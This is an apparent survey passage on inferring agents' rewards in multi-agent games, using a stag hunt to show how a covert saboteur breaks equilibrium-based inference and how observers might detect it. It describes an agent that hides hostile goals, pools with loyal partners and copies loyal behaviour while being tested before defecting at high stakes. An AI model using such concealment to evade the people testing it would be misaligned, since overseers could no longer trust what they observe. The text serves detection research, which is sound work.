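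Each of these tests also depends on which rewards the observer considers. The zero reward makes any behaviour a Nash equilibrium, and any single record of independent play in which every action appears fits a QRE under some payoffs. The two-partner test refutes Nash only if the hunter's payoffs stay the same and the hunter cares about the outcome. *Game-to-Real Gap* (2026) makes the related point that, in prediction, a game and a solution concept together form the model. A bad fit shows that the game or the solution concept is wrong, but does not show which.

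Even a logit model with the right payoffs needs an assumption about what each agent expects the others to do. *MA-UITD* uses the same formula for QRE and level-k reasoning, but with different expectations about the other agents. In a QRE, agents predict each other's policies correctly. In level-k reasoning, each agent expects the others to reason one step less than it does. A hunter one step above random play would expect its partner to choose stag or hare with equal probability. If that hunter goes for stag 80% of the time at $\tau = 0.433$, then $x + y = 1.2$, and taking $y = -1$ gives $x = 2.2$ instead of the QRE value of 1.

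Watching the hunter with new partners may not settle which model is right. If its behaviour never changes, the hunter may be ignoring what its partners do, or its payoffs may not depend on what they do. *MA-UITD* avoids the question by estimating each agent's expectations from how the others behave, which assumes that the agents predict each other correctly.

### Fitting each concept to data from the others

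A good way to test how much the solution concept matters is to generate play from known rewards under each concept, then infer rewards from each dataset under every concept. The next step is to change the game and check how well each inferred reward predicts the agents' new behaviour. This step is important because two rewards can explain the original play equally well but give opposite predictions in a different game.

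In *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations*, Li, Chiu and colleagues (2023) inferred agents' costs under two kinds of Nash equilibrium. Agents in a feedback equilibrium respond to the state at every step, while those in an open-loop equilibrium commit to a whole sequence of actions at the start. Li and colleagues simulated a car guiding another car into a lane, with both playing a feedback equilibrium. They hid the cars' speeds and nine of the 40 time steps, and added noise to the rest. They then inferred the drivers' costs under each assumption and predicted the cars' paths from new starting positions.

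The feedback method recovered the costs more accurately and predicted the new paths better. But Li and colleagues didn't run the reverse test on open-loop data, and the two methods also used different algorithms. They also prove that two sets of costs that aren't rescaled versions of each other can produce identical feedback play from every starting position. In such a game, observing play from a new starting position wouldn't identify the costs, even with the right solution concept.

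Noti (2021), in *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*, compared more solution concepts, using data from people instead of simulated agents. In the experiments, 108 groups of eight people played 200 rounds of 12 two-player games with two actions per player. Noti hid one of a game's eight payoffs at a time and inferred it from how often the players chose each action. Applying this method to the stag hunt, with the payoff for a joint stag hunt hidden, would leave one equation with one unknown. From the 80% record, Nash would give a payoff of 1.25, while QRE at the right temperature would give the true value of 2.

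The true payoffs ranged from 0 to 22. The root-mean-square error of the inferred payoffs was 3.41 under Nash, 2.82 under QRE, 2.39 under a model in which players respond to a small sample of their opponents' past actions, and 2.32 under "quantal regret", which assumes only that players tend towards behaviour that leaves them with less regret. The QRE estimates were within 3 points of the true payoff 83% of the time, compared with 81% for quantal regret and 69% for Nash. Quantal regret had a lower root-mean-square error than QRE because fewer of its errors were large.

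This is better evidence than a test in which the data and the method share the same assumption, because nobody programmed these players to follow any of the models. QRE had an advantage, since its noise level was fitted to the same experiments using the true payoffs. Hiding only one payoff also removes most of the ambiguity that makes the inverse problem hard. Noti didn't test correlated equilibrium or use the inferred payoffs to predict play in a changed game.

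The stag hunt is small enough to do the whole test by hand. The next table shows the $x$ that an observer would infer from three kinds of play. The observer already knows that $y = -1$ and, when assuming QRE, that $\tau = 0.433$. The true value of $x$ is 1 in all three cases.

| How the hunters actually play | Assuming Nash | Assuming correlated equilibrium | Assuming QRE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
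| Nash: always stag | 0 or more | 0 or more | Infinite |
| Correlated: stag on the 90% of mornings that are clear, otherwise hare | 0.11 | 0 or more | 1.17 |
| QRE: stag 80% of the time, independently | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

(In the second row, the Nash and QRE observers use only the separate frequencies. The joint record would have told them that the hunters weren't choosing independently.)

Suppose one hunter gets a new partner who goes for stag 60% of the time. Under the true reward, the hunter does better with stag, by $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ on average. An observer who had inferred $x = 0.11$ or $x = 0.25$ would predict hare, and one who knew only that $x$ is at least 0 couldn't predict either way. Every QRE estimate, including the infinite one, correctly predicts stag. That success depends heavily on knowing the temperature. If the observer assumed a temperature of 0.1 instead of 0.433, they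 would infer $x = 0.42$ from the 80% record and predict hare.

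## Why a covert saboteur breaks the equilibrium assumption

Equilibrium-based methods can handle agents who want to harm each other, as long as the agents know it. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games*, assume that each player follows a minimax policy, which gets the best result available against an opponent trying to prevent it. *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example* (2014) states that this model assumes each player has perfect knowledge of the other's rewards.

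### An open saboteur

Suppose a loyal hunter with the usual stag hunt payoffs has a partner whose reward is the negative of the loyal hunter's. This saboteur gets −2 when they bring down a stag together, −1 when the loyal hunter catches a hare, and 0 when the loyal hunter waits for a stag alone. Its $x$ is therefore −2 and its $y$ is 0, so it strongly prefers to hunt hare when its partner hunts stag and is indifferent when its partner hunts hare.

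If the loyal hunter knows this, it hunts hare and earns 1 whatever the saboteur does. The saboteur can go for stag on up to half the mornings without giving the loyal hunter a reason to change. If it does so on 30% of mornings, an observer who assumes a Nash equilibrium infers $0.3x + 0.7y \le 0$ for the loyal hunter, which the true values satisfy. For the saboteur, the observer infers $y = 0$, which is also correct.

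So known hostility doesn't break the equilibrium assumption. It also does limited damage, because the loyal hunter still gets its hare. If the loyal hunter didn't know about the hostility, it would hunt stag and get nothing, so secrecy raises the saboteur's payoff by 1 each morning for as long as the loyal hunter trusts it.

Liao and colleagues suggest using their zero-sum method in cybersecurity to infer a defender's objectives from a record of attacks and responses. This fits the equilibrium assumption if both sides know the attacker's goal, but the assumption already fails if the defender knows only that it is under attack.

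### What the players have to know

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, worked out what players must know for their play to be a Nash equilibrium. In the simplest case, each player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others will do. Players usually can't be sure of each other's actions, so Aumann and Brandenburger also consider players who only assign probabilities to those actions, called conjectures. Two players' conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both know all the payoffs, both know that both are rational, and each knows the other's conjecture. Three or more players must also share a common prior, and their conjectures must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

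A covert saboteur removes this knowledge. The loyal hunter is sure it is playing a stag hunt with a loyal partner, but the saboteur knows otherwise, so there is no single game that both know they are playing. A larger team would also need to agree on what to expect from the saboteur, and that agreement ends if one member becomes suspicious before the others.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Aumann and Brandenburger note that players can reach an equilibrium by accident. The loyal hunter also doesn't need to know the saboteur's reward if it has learned the saboteur's habits. After twenty mornings of watching its partner hunt hare, it can hunt hare too, which returns the pair to a Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium assumption therefore fails mainly while the teammates mispredict the saboteur's actions.

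### Four illustrations in the stag hunt

The four cases below are illustrations worked out by hand, not experiments. The loyal hunter has $x = 1$ and $y = -1$, and the saboteur has $x = -2$ and $y = 0$. The observer assumes the players are in a Nash equilibrium and doesn't suspect anyone.

| Loyal hunter, saboteur | Inferred for the loyal hunter | Inferred for the saboteur |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stag, hare | $y \ge 0$ (wrong) | $x \le 0$ (right) |
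| Stag, stag | $x \ge 0$ (right) | $x \ge 0$ (wrong) |
| Each hunts stag 80% of the time, independently | $4x + y = 0$ (wrong, it is 3) | $4x + y = 0$ (wrong, it is −8) |
| Hare, hare | $y \le 0$ (right) | $y \le 0$ (right) |

In the first row, the observer infers the wrong payoffs for the victim, the loyal hunter. The loyal hunter goes for stag because it expects its partner to do the same. If it expects this with probability $\hat q$, its choice shows only that $\hat q x + (1-\hat q)y \ge 0$, which is true of its actual payoffs whenever $\hat q$ is at least one half. The Nash constraint replaces this expectation with the saboteur's actual behaviour, which sets $\hat q$ to zero and leaves $y \ge 0$. The observer therefore concludes that the loyal hunter doesn't mind waiting for a stag alone, or even likes it. An observer looking for the one team member with odd preferences would conclude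 that both hunters have them. If a stag took three hunters to bring down, a single saboteur could make both of its teammates look odd.

More data doesn't help while the loyal hunter keeps trusting its partner. The error is largest under QRE, where more consistent behaviour implies a stronger preference. Suppose the saboteur never hunts stag and the observer assumes $\tau = 0.433$. The loyal hunter's estimated $y$ is then 0.6 if it goes for stag on 80% of mornings, and about 1.7 if it does so on 98%. Nash and correlated equilibrium at least allow $y = 0$. The estimates improve once the loyal hunter gives up. If it hunts stag for the first 20 mornings and hare for the next 80, QRE gives $y = -0.6$, which has the right sign, and exact Nash gives $y = 0$.

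In the second row, the saboteur is cooperating for now, perhaps because it can do more harm by deserting later. Suppose that ten ordinary mornings lead up to a bear hunt, in which a hunter whose partner deserts it loses 30. If the saboteur deserts on the first morning, the loyal hunter gets nothing that day, switches to hare, skips the bear and ends up with 9. If the saboteur waits until the bear hunt, the loyal hunter gets 20 from the stags, then loses 30 and ends up with −10.

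The ten mornings before the bear hunt look exactly like ten mornings with a loyal partner. Because the observer treats each morning as a complete game, all three solution concepts imply $x \ge 0$ for the saboteur and so exclude its true reward. If the bear hunt were included as a later state, the true reward could be feasible again, but a loyal reward would be feasible too. Observing more ordinary mornings would not distinguish the two; *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* found a similar limit for an observer who sees only one fixed pair of policies. QRE again does worst. If the loyal hunter always hunts stag and the saboteur joins in on 98% of mornings, the saboteur's inferred $x$ is about 1.7, which makes it look more committed to the stag than a loyal hunter, whose $x$ is 1.

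In the third row, the saboteur hunts hare on one morning in five, at random, so a partner who hunts stag averages 1.6 instead of 2. If its partner also hunts stag 80% of the time, a loyal hunter with a temperature of 0.433 would hunt hare just as often and do just as much damage. An observer who assumes QRE at that temperature infers $0.8x + 0.2y = 0.6$ for both hunters, but the true value for the saboteur is −1.6.

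Nash and correlated equilibrium also give wrong results for both hunters, but they imply that the hunters are indifferent between stag and hare, whereas QRE implies that the saboteur prefers stag. QRE is meant to allow for mistakes, and it can't distinguish them from deliberate harm that occurs equally often. The problem is worse when the temperature is unknown. If the partner chooses stag 80% of the time, a hunter who chose hare on two mornings in five would fit the loyal payoffs at a temperature of about 1.5. Estimating the temperature from the data, as Virk and colleagues do, doesn't show whether a choice of hare was a mistake.

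A longer record with the same frequencies wouldn't help, but mornings with higher stakes might, because a loyal hunter makes fewer mistakes when they reduce its payoff more. If a shared stag were worth 4 to each hunter, a loyal hunter with an 80% partner would choose hare less than once in a hundred mornings, while the saboteur would have more reason to choose hare.

In the last row, both hunters go for hare every morning. The Nash condition is consistent with both hunters' true rewards, but two loyal hunters stuck in the poorer equilibrium would produce the same record, so another hundred mornings of hare would add no information. Records of the early mornings, if the observer has them, might show which hunter abandoned the stag first. QRE again leads the observer to exaggerate, inferring that the saboteur strongly dislikes hunting stag alone when it is actually indifferent. The most misleading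 assumption is again that the agents have chosen the equilibrium with the highest total reward, because it implies that the team has lost nothing.

### What a hidden type reveals

Game theorists model a secret like the saboteur's by giving each player a type, which determines the player's reward and is known only to that player. The others assign probabilities to the player's possible types and update them as they watch. In a separating equilibrium, different types behave differently, so the others can infer a player's type from its behaviour. In a pooling equilibrium, all types behave alike, so the others learn nothing about type by watching. A saboteur who hunts hare from the first morning separates itself from loyal partners, while one who waits for the bear hunt pools with them until then.

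Once the model includes types, a loyal hunter going for stag while a saboteur goes for hare can be an equilibrium. Suppose one partner in ten is a saboteur who always hunts hare, and the rest always hunt stag. A hunter who doesn't know its partner's type would earn 1.8 on average by going for stag and 1 by going for hare, so it is right to choose stag, even though it gets nothing one time in ten. In that case, the observer was wrong about what the loyal hunter knew.

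The loyal hunter can learn from its partner's choices over several mornings. Suppose that loyal partners also hunt hare by mistake 20% of the time. After the partner hunts hare once, the probability that it is a saboteur rises from 10% to 36%. The chance that the partner will hunt stag the next morning is still 51%, so the loyal hunter should try stag again. After a second hare, the probability of sabotage is 74% and the chance that the partner will hunt stag is only 21%. The loyal hunter should then switch to hare, so the saboteur benefits from its secrecy for two mornings.

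To get more, the saboteur would have to look loyal part of the time. Gilpin and Sandholm describe the general trade-off between using private information for a short-term gain and concealing it to keep a long-term advantage. An agent can also plan its behaviour to mislead someone trying to infer its reward, and *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) includes this possibility in its model.

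### How much of a secret to use

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied this trade-off in the 1960s for long zero-sum games in which one player has a secret. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) sets out the standard model. Chance picks one of several payoff matrices, with probabilities $p$ that both players know, and only the informed player learns which one. The two then play that matrix repeatedly. They see each other's actions but not necessarily the payoffs, and they care about their long-run average payoff.

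Let $u(p)$ be what the informed player can secure per round if it ignores its secret, so that both players are in effect playing the average of the matrices. It can do better if it is worth giving something away. By letting its early actions depend on the secret, it can move the opponent's belief from $p$ to one of several new beliefs $p_s$, with probabilities $\lambda_s$. The new beliefs must average out to the old one, but the informed player can produce any set of beliefs that does. It then plays as if it had no further information. Aumann and Maschler proved that the best it can secure in the long run is

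$$\operatorname{cav} u(p) = \max\Big\{\sum_s \lambda_s\, u(p_s) \;:\; \sum_s \lambda_s\, p_s = p,\ \ \lambda_s \ge 0,\ \ \sum_s \lambda_s = 1\Big\}.$$

The name is short for concavification, because $\operatorname{cav} u$ is the smallest concave function that is never below $u$. The informed player can't do better because using the secret changes the opponent's belief, and the belief can only change so much in total before it settles down. From then on, the informed player's actions hardly depend on the secret. In a game of $T$ rounds, where $M$ is the largest payoff in absolute value and $p_k$ is the probability of matrix $k$, the secret can add at most

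$$\frac{M}{\sqrt T}\sum_k \sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}$$

per round to the long-run value.

One of Renault's examples can be recast as a game between an intruder and a guard. One of two rooms, chosen with equal probability, contains something valuable, and only the intruder knows which. Every night the intruder enters one room and the guard watches one. The intruder scores 1 if it enters the valuable room while the guard is watching the other, and 0 otherwise. The guard sees which room the intruder enters but not what it takes.

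If the intruder entered the valuable room on the first night, the guard would know which room to watch and the intruder would gain nothing after that. If it tosses a coin each night to pick a room, it enters the valuable room half the time and finds it unguarded on half of those nights, for an average of 1/4. Here $u(p) = p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the first room is the valuable one. This function is already concave, so the intruder can't improve on 1/4 in the long run. Knowing which room is valuable could add at most 0.1 per night over 100 nights, and at most 0.01 over 10,000 nights.

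Under complete pooling, the intruder visits the two rooms equally often whichever one it values, so no method that uses only the actions can recover its reward.

Concealment isn't always the best policy. When the opponent can't do anything useful with the secret, the informed player can use it freely. In another of Renault's examples, the informed player earns 0 in the long run by revealing everything or nothing, but 1 by revealing part of the secret. The opponent's belief moves from 1/2 to either 3/4 or 1/4 in the first round and stays there. An observer who knew the informed player's strategy would be 75% sure of its reward after one round, and watching more rounds wouldn't make the observer any surer.

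Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025), in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, extend part of the theorem to any payoff that depends only on how play goes in the long run. The most the informed player can guarantee is still $\operatorname{cav} u(p)$, and that player needs to reveal information only once, at the start. But they also give such a game in which the other player can't hold the informed player's payoff to that amount.

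### Limits for teams

The theorem covers two players whose interests are opposed regardless of the secret. In a team with a possible saboteur, the players' interests are opposed only if the partner is a saboteur. If the partner is loyal, both players gain from cooperating.

For two-player games that aren't zero-sum, Renault describes equilibria called joint plans. The informed player reveals some of its secret, the two players follow an agreed pattern of actions, and each punishes the other for departing from it. At least one such equilibrium always exists when both players see each other's actions, but a game can have others that reveal different amounts. *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side* shows that, when the players are patient, equilibria with a finite number of revelations come close to every equilibrium payoff.

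Jonathan Shalev proved in 1994 that if the uninformed player knows its own payoffs, as a loyal teammate normally would, any payoffs that two players can reach in equilibrium can also be reached in an equilibrium that reveals the secret completely. Any long-run payoff that a saboteur can get in an equilibrium of such a game is therefore available without secrecy, though the saboteur may still choose an equilibrium that doesn't reveal its type.

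The long-run average also leaves out the kind of harm a patient saboteur might be waiting to cause. A single bear hunt, however badly it ends, has no effect on an average over infinitely many mornings. Aumann and Maschler's strategies remain nearly optimal with discounted rewards if the players are patient enough, but then one morning's payoff is still only a small part of the total.

Results for larger teams are scarce. Renault lists as an open question whether a long-run equilibrium always exists with more than two players, even if only one is uninformed. Changes in team membership are another complication. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players* (Waizmann, 2022) replaces the uninformed player with a series of short-lived ones. The theorem still holds if each newcomer can see all past actions. If newcomers see them imperfectly, the informed player can sometimes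 earn more than it could against a single long-lived opponent.

The theory also assumes that the informed player knows how suspicious the other is. Sylvain Sorin and Shmuel Zamir showed in 1985 that the game may have no value without this knowledge, and a covert saboteur may well lack it. The uninformed player must also have considered sabotage possible from the start. A teammate who initially gives it zero probability can't raise that probability by Bayes' rule, however many hares its partner catches, but an outside observer can start from a different belief.

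## Inferring a possible saboteur's reward when teammates do not know it

Equilibrium methods give wrong results for a team with a covert saboteur because the loyal agents respond to the partner they think they have, not to the saboteur's behaviour. An observer who suspects sabotage can still assume equilibrium but model the game as one in which only the saboteur knows its reward, or can drop that assumption and model each agent's beliefs. An observer who can intervene can also change the partners or the stakes and watch how the suspect reacts.

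The evidence for these methods comes from related problems, such as defending against attackers already known to be hostile, or working with loyal teammates who start as strangers. None of the works that propose these methods tests an equilibrium-based method on a team with a covert saboteur.

### A hidden reward as a type

Zhang and colleagues call their model non-cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. An attacker and a defender play a zero-sum Markov game, but only the attacker knows the reward. The reward depends on the attacker's intent $\theta$, which might be to steal payment details or to shut down machinery. The game proceeds as follows:

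1. Chance draws a starting state and an intent from a distribution that both players know. Only the attacker learns the intent.
2. Both players act at the same moment, and the state changes.
3. Both see the actions and the new state, but not the reward. They then act again.

Let $b(\theta)$ be the probability of each intent and $\pi_A$ the attacker's policy. After the attacker takes action $a$ in state $s$, Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities:

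$$b'(\theta) = \frac{\pi_A(a \mid s,\theta)\, b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} \pi_A(a \mid s,\theta')\, b(\theta')}.$$

This is the step that infers the reward.

The attacker plans with this in mind. The value of the game depends on the state and on the current belief:

$$v(s,b) = \max_{\pi_A} \min_{\pi_D}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,d,s';\theta) + \gamma\, v(s',b')\big],$$

where $d$ is the defender's action and $\pi_D$ its policy. An action that earns a lot now may give the intent away and so lower $v(s',b')$. Solving the equation gives the attacker the best balance between the two.

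The defender can't use this equation, because updating the belief requires knowing the attacker's policy. Zhang and colleagues therefore build a second game, in which the attacker chooses its own intent and receives a payoff $\zeta(\theta)$ for it. The defender tracks these payoffs instead of a belief, and can update them from the actions and states it sees. The defender's equilibrium strategy in the second game is also an equilibrium strategy in the original. Beliefs and payoffs vary continuously, so the algorithm solves linear programs at a limited number of points and interpolates between them.

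In their example, a thief and a guard each choose between a museum and a gallery. An unguarded raid earns the thief $\theta$ at the museum or $1-\theta$ at the gallery, and a guarded one earns half as much on average. Old records suggest that $\theta = 1/3$, so a guard who relies on them always watches the gallery. But this thief has $\theta = 2/3$, and earns 4/3 by raiding the museum on two nights. A guard who doesn't assume a value of $\theta$ tosses a coin to choose a site on the first night, sees the thief at the museum, and watches the museum on the second night. The thief then earns an average of 1/2 on the first night and 1/3 on the second, or 5/6 in total.

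The thief in this calculation does not try to mislead the guard. If it raided the gallery first, it would earn only 1/4 that night, but the guard would then watch the gallery and leave the museum unguarded. The thief would finish with 11/12, which is more than 5/6, so the strategies in the example aren't an equilibrium. A guard has to consider that the first raid may have been meant to mislead it.

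Zhang and colleagues also simulated attacks on random networks of six to ten nodes, with 20 networks of each size and ten possible intents. Attackers earned less against a defender who learned during the attack than against one who relied on an intent inferred from earlier attacks. The earlier intent generally differed from the current one, so the experiment mainly shows the benefit of adapting when a goal changes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the adaptive defender did well because an attacker must eventually stop deceiving and pursue its real goal. This helps a defender less when the goal is a single act, such as deserting at the bear hunt.

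Their defender also knows from the start that it faces an enemy. A model of a covert saboteur must include at least one loyal type among the partner's possible types. The players' interests are then not always opposed, so the zero-sum equations don't apply.

In party games such as Werewolf and Avalon, most players are loyal types, but a minority are secretly assigned to a hostile team, and the rest have to work out whom to trust. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati et al.) defined equilibrium for such games and computed exact equilibria for Avalon with five and six players. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino et al., 2019) introduced DeepRole, an agent that learned five-player Avalon by playing against itself. DeepRole tracks the probability of each possible assignment of roles, and it did better than human players both as a teammate and as an opponent. However, everyone in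 Avalon knows from the rules how many traitors there are and what they want, while an observer of a real team may not know either.

### Modelling what teammates believe

Wu and colleagues drop the requirement that agents predict each other correctly. In their method, the observer first lists plausible reward functions for a teammate and uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each would have looked to the other agent at every point in the task. The observer then runs single-agent IRL on each agent in turn, simulating its teammate according to those changing beliefs instead of the teammate's actual policy.

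This corrects the mistake of blaming the victim. Take again the loyal hunter who starts with a 10% suspicion. As its partner keeps hunting hare, its expectation that the partner will hunt stag falls to 51% on the second morning and 21% on the third, so it hunts stag twice and then switches to hare. If it always chooses what looks best, the second and third mornings imply

$$0.51x + 0.49y \ge 0, \qquad 0.21x + 0.79y \le 0.$$

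With $x$ fixed at 1, $y$ is between about −1.1 and −0.3, a range that includes the true value of −1. An observer who assumed Nash equilibrium would have concluded from the first two mornings that $y \ge 0$.

The inference about $y$ now depends on getting the hunter's beliefs right. If the hunter had never considered sabotage, it would have kept hunting stag on the third morning. An observer who wrongly assumed that the hunter gave sabotage a 10% probability would then infer that $y$ is at least −0.27, and would again think that the hunter hardly minds being deserted.

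Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated search-and-rescue task. A medic treated victims, an explorer searched for them, and both were needed to evacuate a victim. The observer had 16 recordings of 25 steps each. When the possible rewards included the teammate's true reward, its exact opposite and no goals, the probability of the opposite reward was very low by the end. When the observer always assumed that the teammate had opposite goals, the reward estimates failed to converge.

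The inferred weights were only roughly right. The medic's true reward put a weight of 0.63 on evacuating victims and 0.03 on waiting, but the method that chose among the three candidates inferred 0.26 and 0.23. An observer who knew the explorer's true reward got similar weights, 0.25 and 0.27, so beliefs about that reward weren't the main cause of the error.

In another test, the demonstrators began without knowing whether their teammate shared their goals, opposed them or had none. Agents trained on the inferred rewards still searched, treated and evacuated about as often as the demonstrators had. But every demonstrator in these experiments was loyal, so the results show only that the method can be used to clear a loyal agent of suspicion. This is easier than identifying a saboteur, because a loyal agent has no reason to hide its goals.

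### Separating ill will from taste

A hunter who hunts hare whenever its partner hunts stag may want the hunt to fail, or may just not like stag. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, give these two motives separate terms. In a group of $n$ agents, agent $i$'s reward is

$$R_i(s,a) = r_i(s,a_i) + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k \ne i} r_k(s,a_k).$$

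The intrinsic reward $r_i$ is what the agent wants for itself, and $\lambda_i$ is the weight it gives to the others' intrinsic rewards. When $\lambda_i$ is 0, the agent is selfish; at 1, it cares about the others as much as itself; and at −1, it wants to hurt them as much as it wants to benefit itself.

Each intrinsic reward depends only on the state and that agent's own action, so an agent can help or harm the others only by changing the state. The stag hunt fits this model if the next state records what each hunter caught. If we ignore discounting, a hunter with the usual intrinsic payoffs then has $x = 1 + 2\lambda$ and $y = -1$, so it deserts a partner who hunts stag if $\lambda$ is below −0.5.

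At $\lambda = -1$, the spiteful hunter's $x$ and $y$ are both −1. A selfish hunter who gets nothing from eating stag has the same values, and the two behave identically with an ordinary partner. They behave differently when the partner also gets nothing from stag. The spiteful hunter can't hurt this partner by deserting, so its $x$ rises to 1 and it joins the hunt, while the selfish hunter still goes for hare.

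Villin and Dimitrakakis extend this idea to $n+1$ agents who play in groups of $n$, so that the observer sees each agent in at least two groups. If every group plays a QRE, the records determine each $\lambda_i$ exactly and each intrinsic reward up to a constant. This requires a rank condition similar to the one for identifying rewards from two partners, and the partners' rewards must also vary between states. In a game with one state, the rank condition always holds, but $\lambda$ has no effect on behaviour and so can't be inferred.

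Their preferred algorithm first estimates the agents' policies from the recordings. It then gives each candidate reward less weight the further each agent's policy is from a logit response to the others. This avoids computing an equilibrium for every candidate. Their other algorithm does compute one, and relies on the claim that the QRE is unique, which is false for the stag hunt at $\tau = 0.433$.

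They tested both on random three-player games with 512 states and four available agents, whose weights ranged from −5 to 5, so many of the agents were openly hostile. The table gives the average squared error in the weights, scaled so that random guessing scores 1. The total amount of data was the same in both columns.

| Method | All four groupings | One grouping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimates policies first | 0.024 | 0.352 |
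| Assumes an exact QRE | 0.040 | 0.059 |

In a second experiment, three simulated cooks worked in pairs, with weights between −0.25 and 0. Villin and Dimitrakakis used the inferred rewards to train an artificial cook with any chosen level of altruism. With recordings of all three pairs, the artificial cook behaved almost exactly as it would have with the true rewards. A rival method that used recordings of only one pair failed to separate the motives. With that method, raising the intended altruism didn't improve the partner's results and in some cases made them worse.

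The model assumes that agents know each other's rewards, and that each agent applies the same altruism weight to everyone else. A covert saboteur's teammates don't know its reward. Even the algorithm that doesn't require a QRE compares each agent's policy with a good response to what the others actually do, so it would treat the loyal hunter's trust as evidence about the hunter's own reward, as the equilibrium methods do. An observer could in principle combine the altruism weight with the changing beliefs that Wu and colleagues use, but would need more data to estimate both.

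### Choosing what the suspect responds to

An observer who has to wait for teammates to change partners may never see the informative pairing. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, the leader can instead choose the policies that the follower responds to.

The proof that a single policy can be insufficient uses two followers whom the leader cannot tell apart. Suppose the leader hunts stag on half the mornings. One follower has $x = 0.5$ and $y = -0.5$ and wants to match the leader. The other has $x = -0.5$ and $y = 0.5$ and wants to do the opposite. Both are indifferent on average, so both toss a fair coin, and the leader learns nothing more by watching longer. But a leader who wants the follower to hunt stag should always hunt stag with the first follower and always hunt hare with the second. The proof constructs a pair like this for any policy the leader might choose.

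The active method avoids this by choosing policies for what they reveal. After a warm-up that covers the leader's different actions, it estimates the follower's reward weights by maximum likelihood and picks the policy that should reduce the remaining uncertainty most. It then repeats this after every response. In the stag hunt, if the leader hunts stag with probability $q$ and the follower does so with probability $p$, one morning provides the following information about $x$ and $y$:

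$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\tau^2}\begin{pmatrix} q^2 & q(1-q)\\ q(1-q) & (1-q)^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first factor is largest when the follower's choice is hard to predict. The matrix shows which combination of $x$ and $y$ is tested that morning. For example, hunting only hare would isolate $y$.

The leader's loss is guaranteed to fall as one over the square root of the number of interactions, but only after the warm-up, whose length can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards relative to the temperature. A careful follower, who rarely makes mistakes, may therefore take a very long time to assess.

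The main experiment simulated poaching in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, using recorded elephant movements. Rangers chose among 23 patrol routes and poachers among 23 places to hunt. The poachers' reward had three unknown weights, for the value of the animals, the presence of patrols and the interaction between the two. Over 50 runs, the active method did about as well on the rangers' original objective as a method that learned from precomputed equilibrium play. Its advantage was larger when the rangers took on new objectives, such as protecting particular areas, and had to predict the poachers' responses without observing them again. The warm-up made little difference.

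The simulated poachers always answered according to their true reward, with a temperature that the observer knew. A saboteur who realises that it is being tested can instead copy a loyal hunter, by hunting stag on 80% of mornings with an 80% partner, 50% with a 50% partner and 20% with a 20% partner. The estimates will then settle on $x = 1$ and $y = -1$, even if the observer chooses better probes.

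With an 80% partner, copying earns the saboteur 1.28 less per morning than always hunting hare, or 12.8 less over ten mornings. That loss is worthwhile if the saboteur can then desert at the bear hunt and gain 30. A longer test would increase the loss, and during the test the saboteur does no more damage than a loyal hunter would.

### Raising the stakes

The observer can also keep the partners and raise the stakes, which should make a loyal hunter more careful. With an 80% partner and a temperature of 0.433, doubling all the payoffs raises its average gain from choosing stag from 0.6 to 1.2, and cuts its hare hunts from 20% of mornings to about 6%. (If the partner also becomes more careful, the rate in the new equilibrium is about 1%.)

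A hunter who still went for hare on 20% of the high-stakes mornings would stand out fairly quickly. Over 50 such mornings, this hunter would choose hare about ten times, compared with three for the loyal hunter. An observer who became suspicious at the seventh choice of hare would wrongly suspect the loyal hunter about 3% of the time and miss the other hunter about 10% of the time.

But not all loyal hunters react this way. The table shows how often five hunters would choose hare at the same temperature, calculated from the logit model rather than measured in experiments. In the last column, only the partner's payoff from a shared stag doubles, from 2 to 4. Except in the second row, the hunter expects its partner to hunt stag 80% of the time, and that expectation stays fixed.

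| Hunter | Usual payoffs | All payoffs doubled | Partner's stag payoff doubled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loyal and trusting | 20% | 6% | 20% |
| Loyal, but expects the partner to hunt stag 40% of the time | 61% | 72% | 61% |
| Slightly spiteful, $\lambda = -0.25$ | 39% | 28% | 61% |
| Saboteur acting openly | 98% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Saboteur copying a loyal hunter | 20% | 6% | 20% |

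Doubling all the payoffs gives the wrong impression of two of these hunters. The distrustful one is loyal but deserts more often, because it now loses more from a wasted morning. The spiteful one deserts less often, because it cares more about its own share of the stag than about its partner's loss.

Raising only the partner's payoff is a better test. The loyal hunters don't react to it directly, and the distrustful one might even hunt stag more, since its partner now has a stronger reason to turn up. The spiteful hunter deserts much more often. The open saboteur has the same incentive, but it already deserts nearly every morning, so its desertion rate can't rise much.

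Both tests assume the temperature stays the same, but people under pressure may make more mistakes. Neither test catches a saboteur who copies a loyal hunter until the stakes are high enough. The most informative stakes are therefore close to the highest the team will face, where being wrong about the suspect also does the most harm.

### Testing whether several agents coordinate

If there may be more than one saboteur, an observer might first want to know whether the suspects are working together. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) approaches this with a method from economics. The method checks whether any utility function could explain an agent's choices before trying to estimate one.

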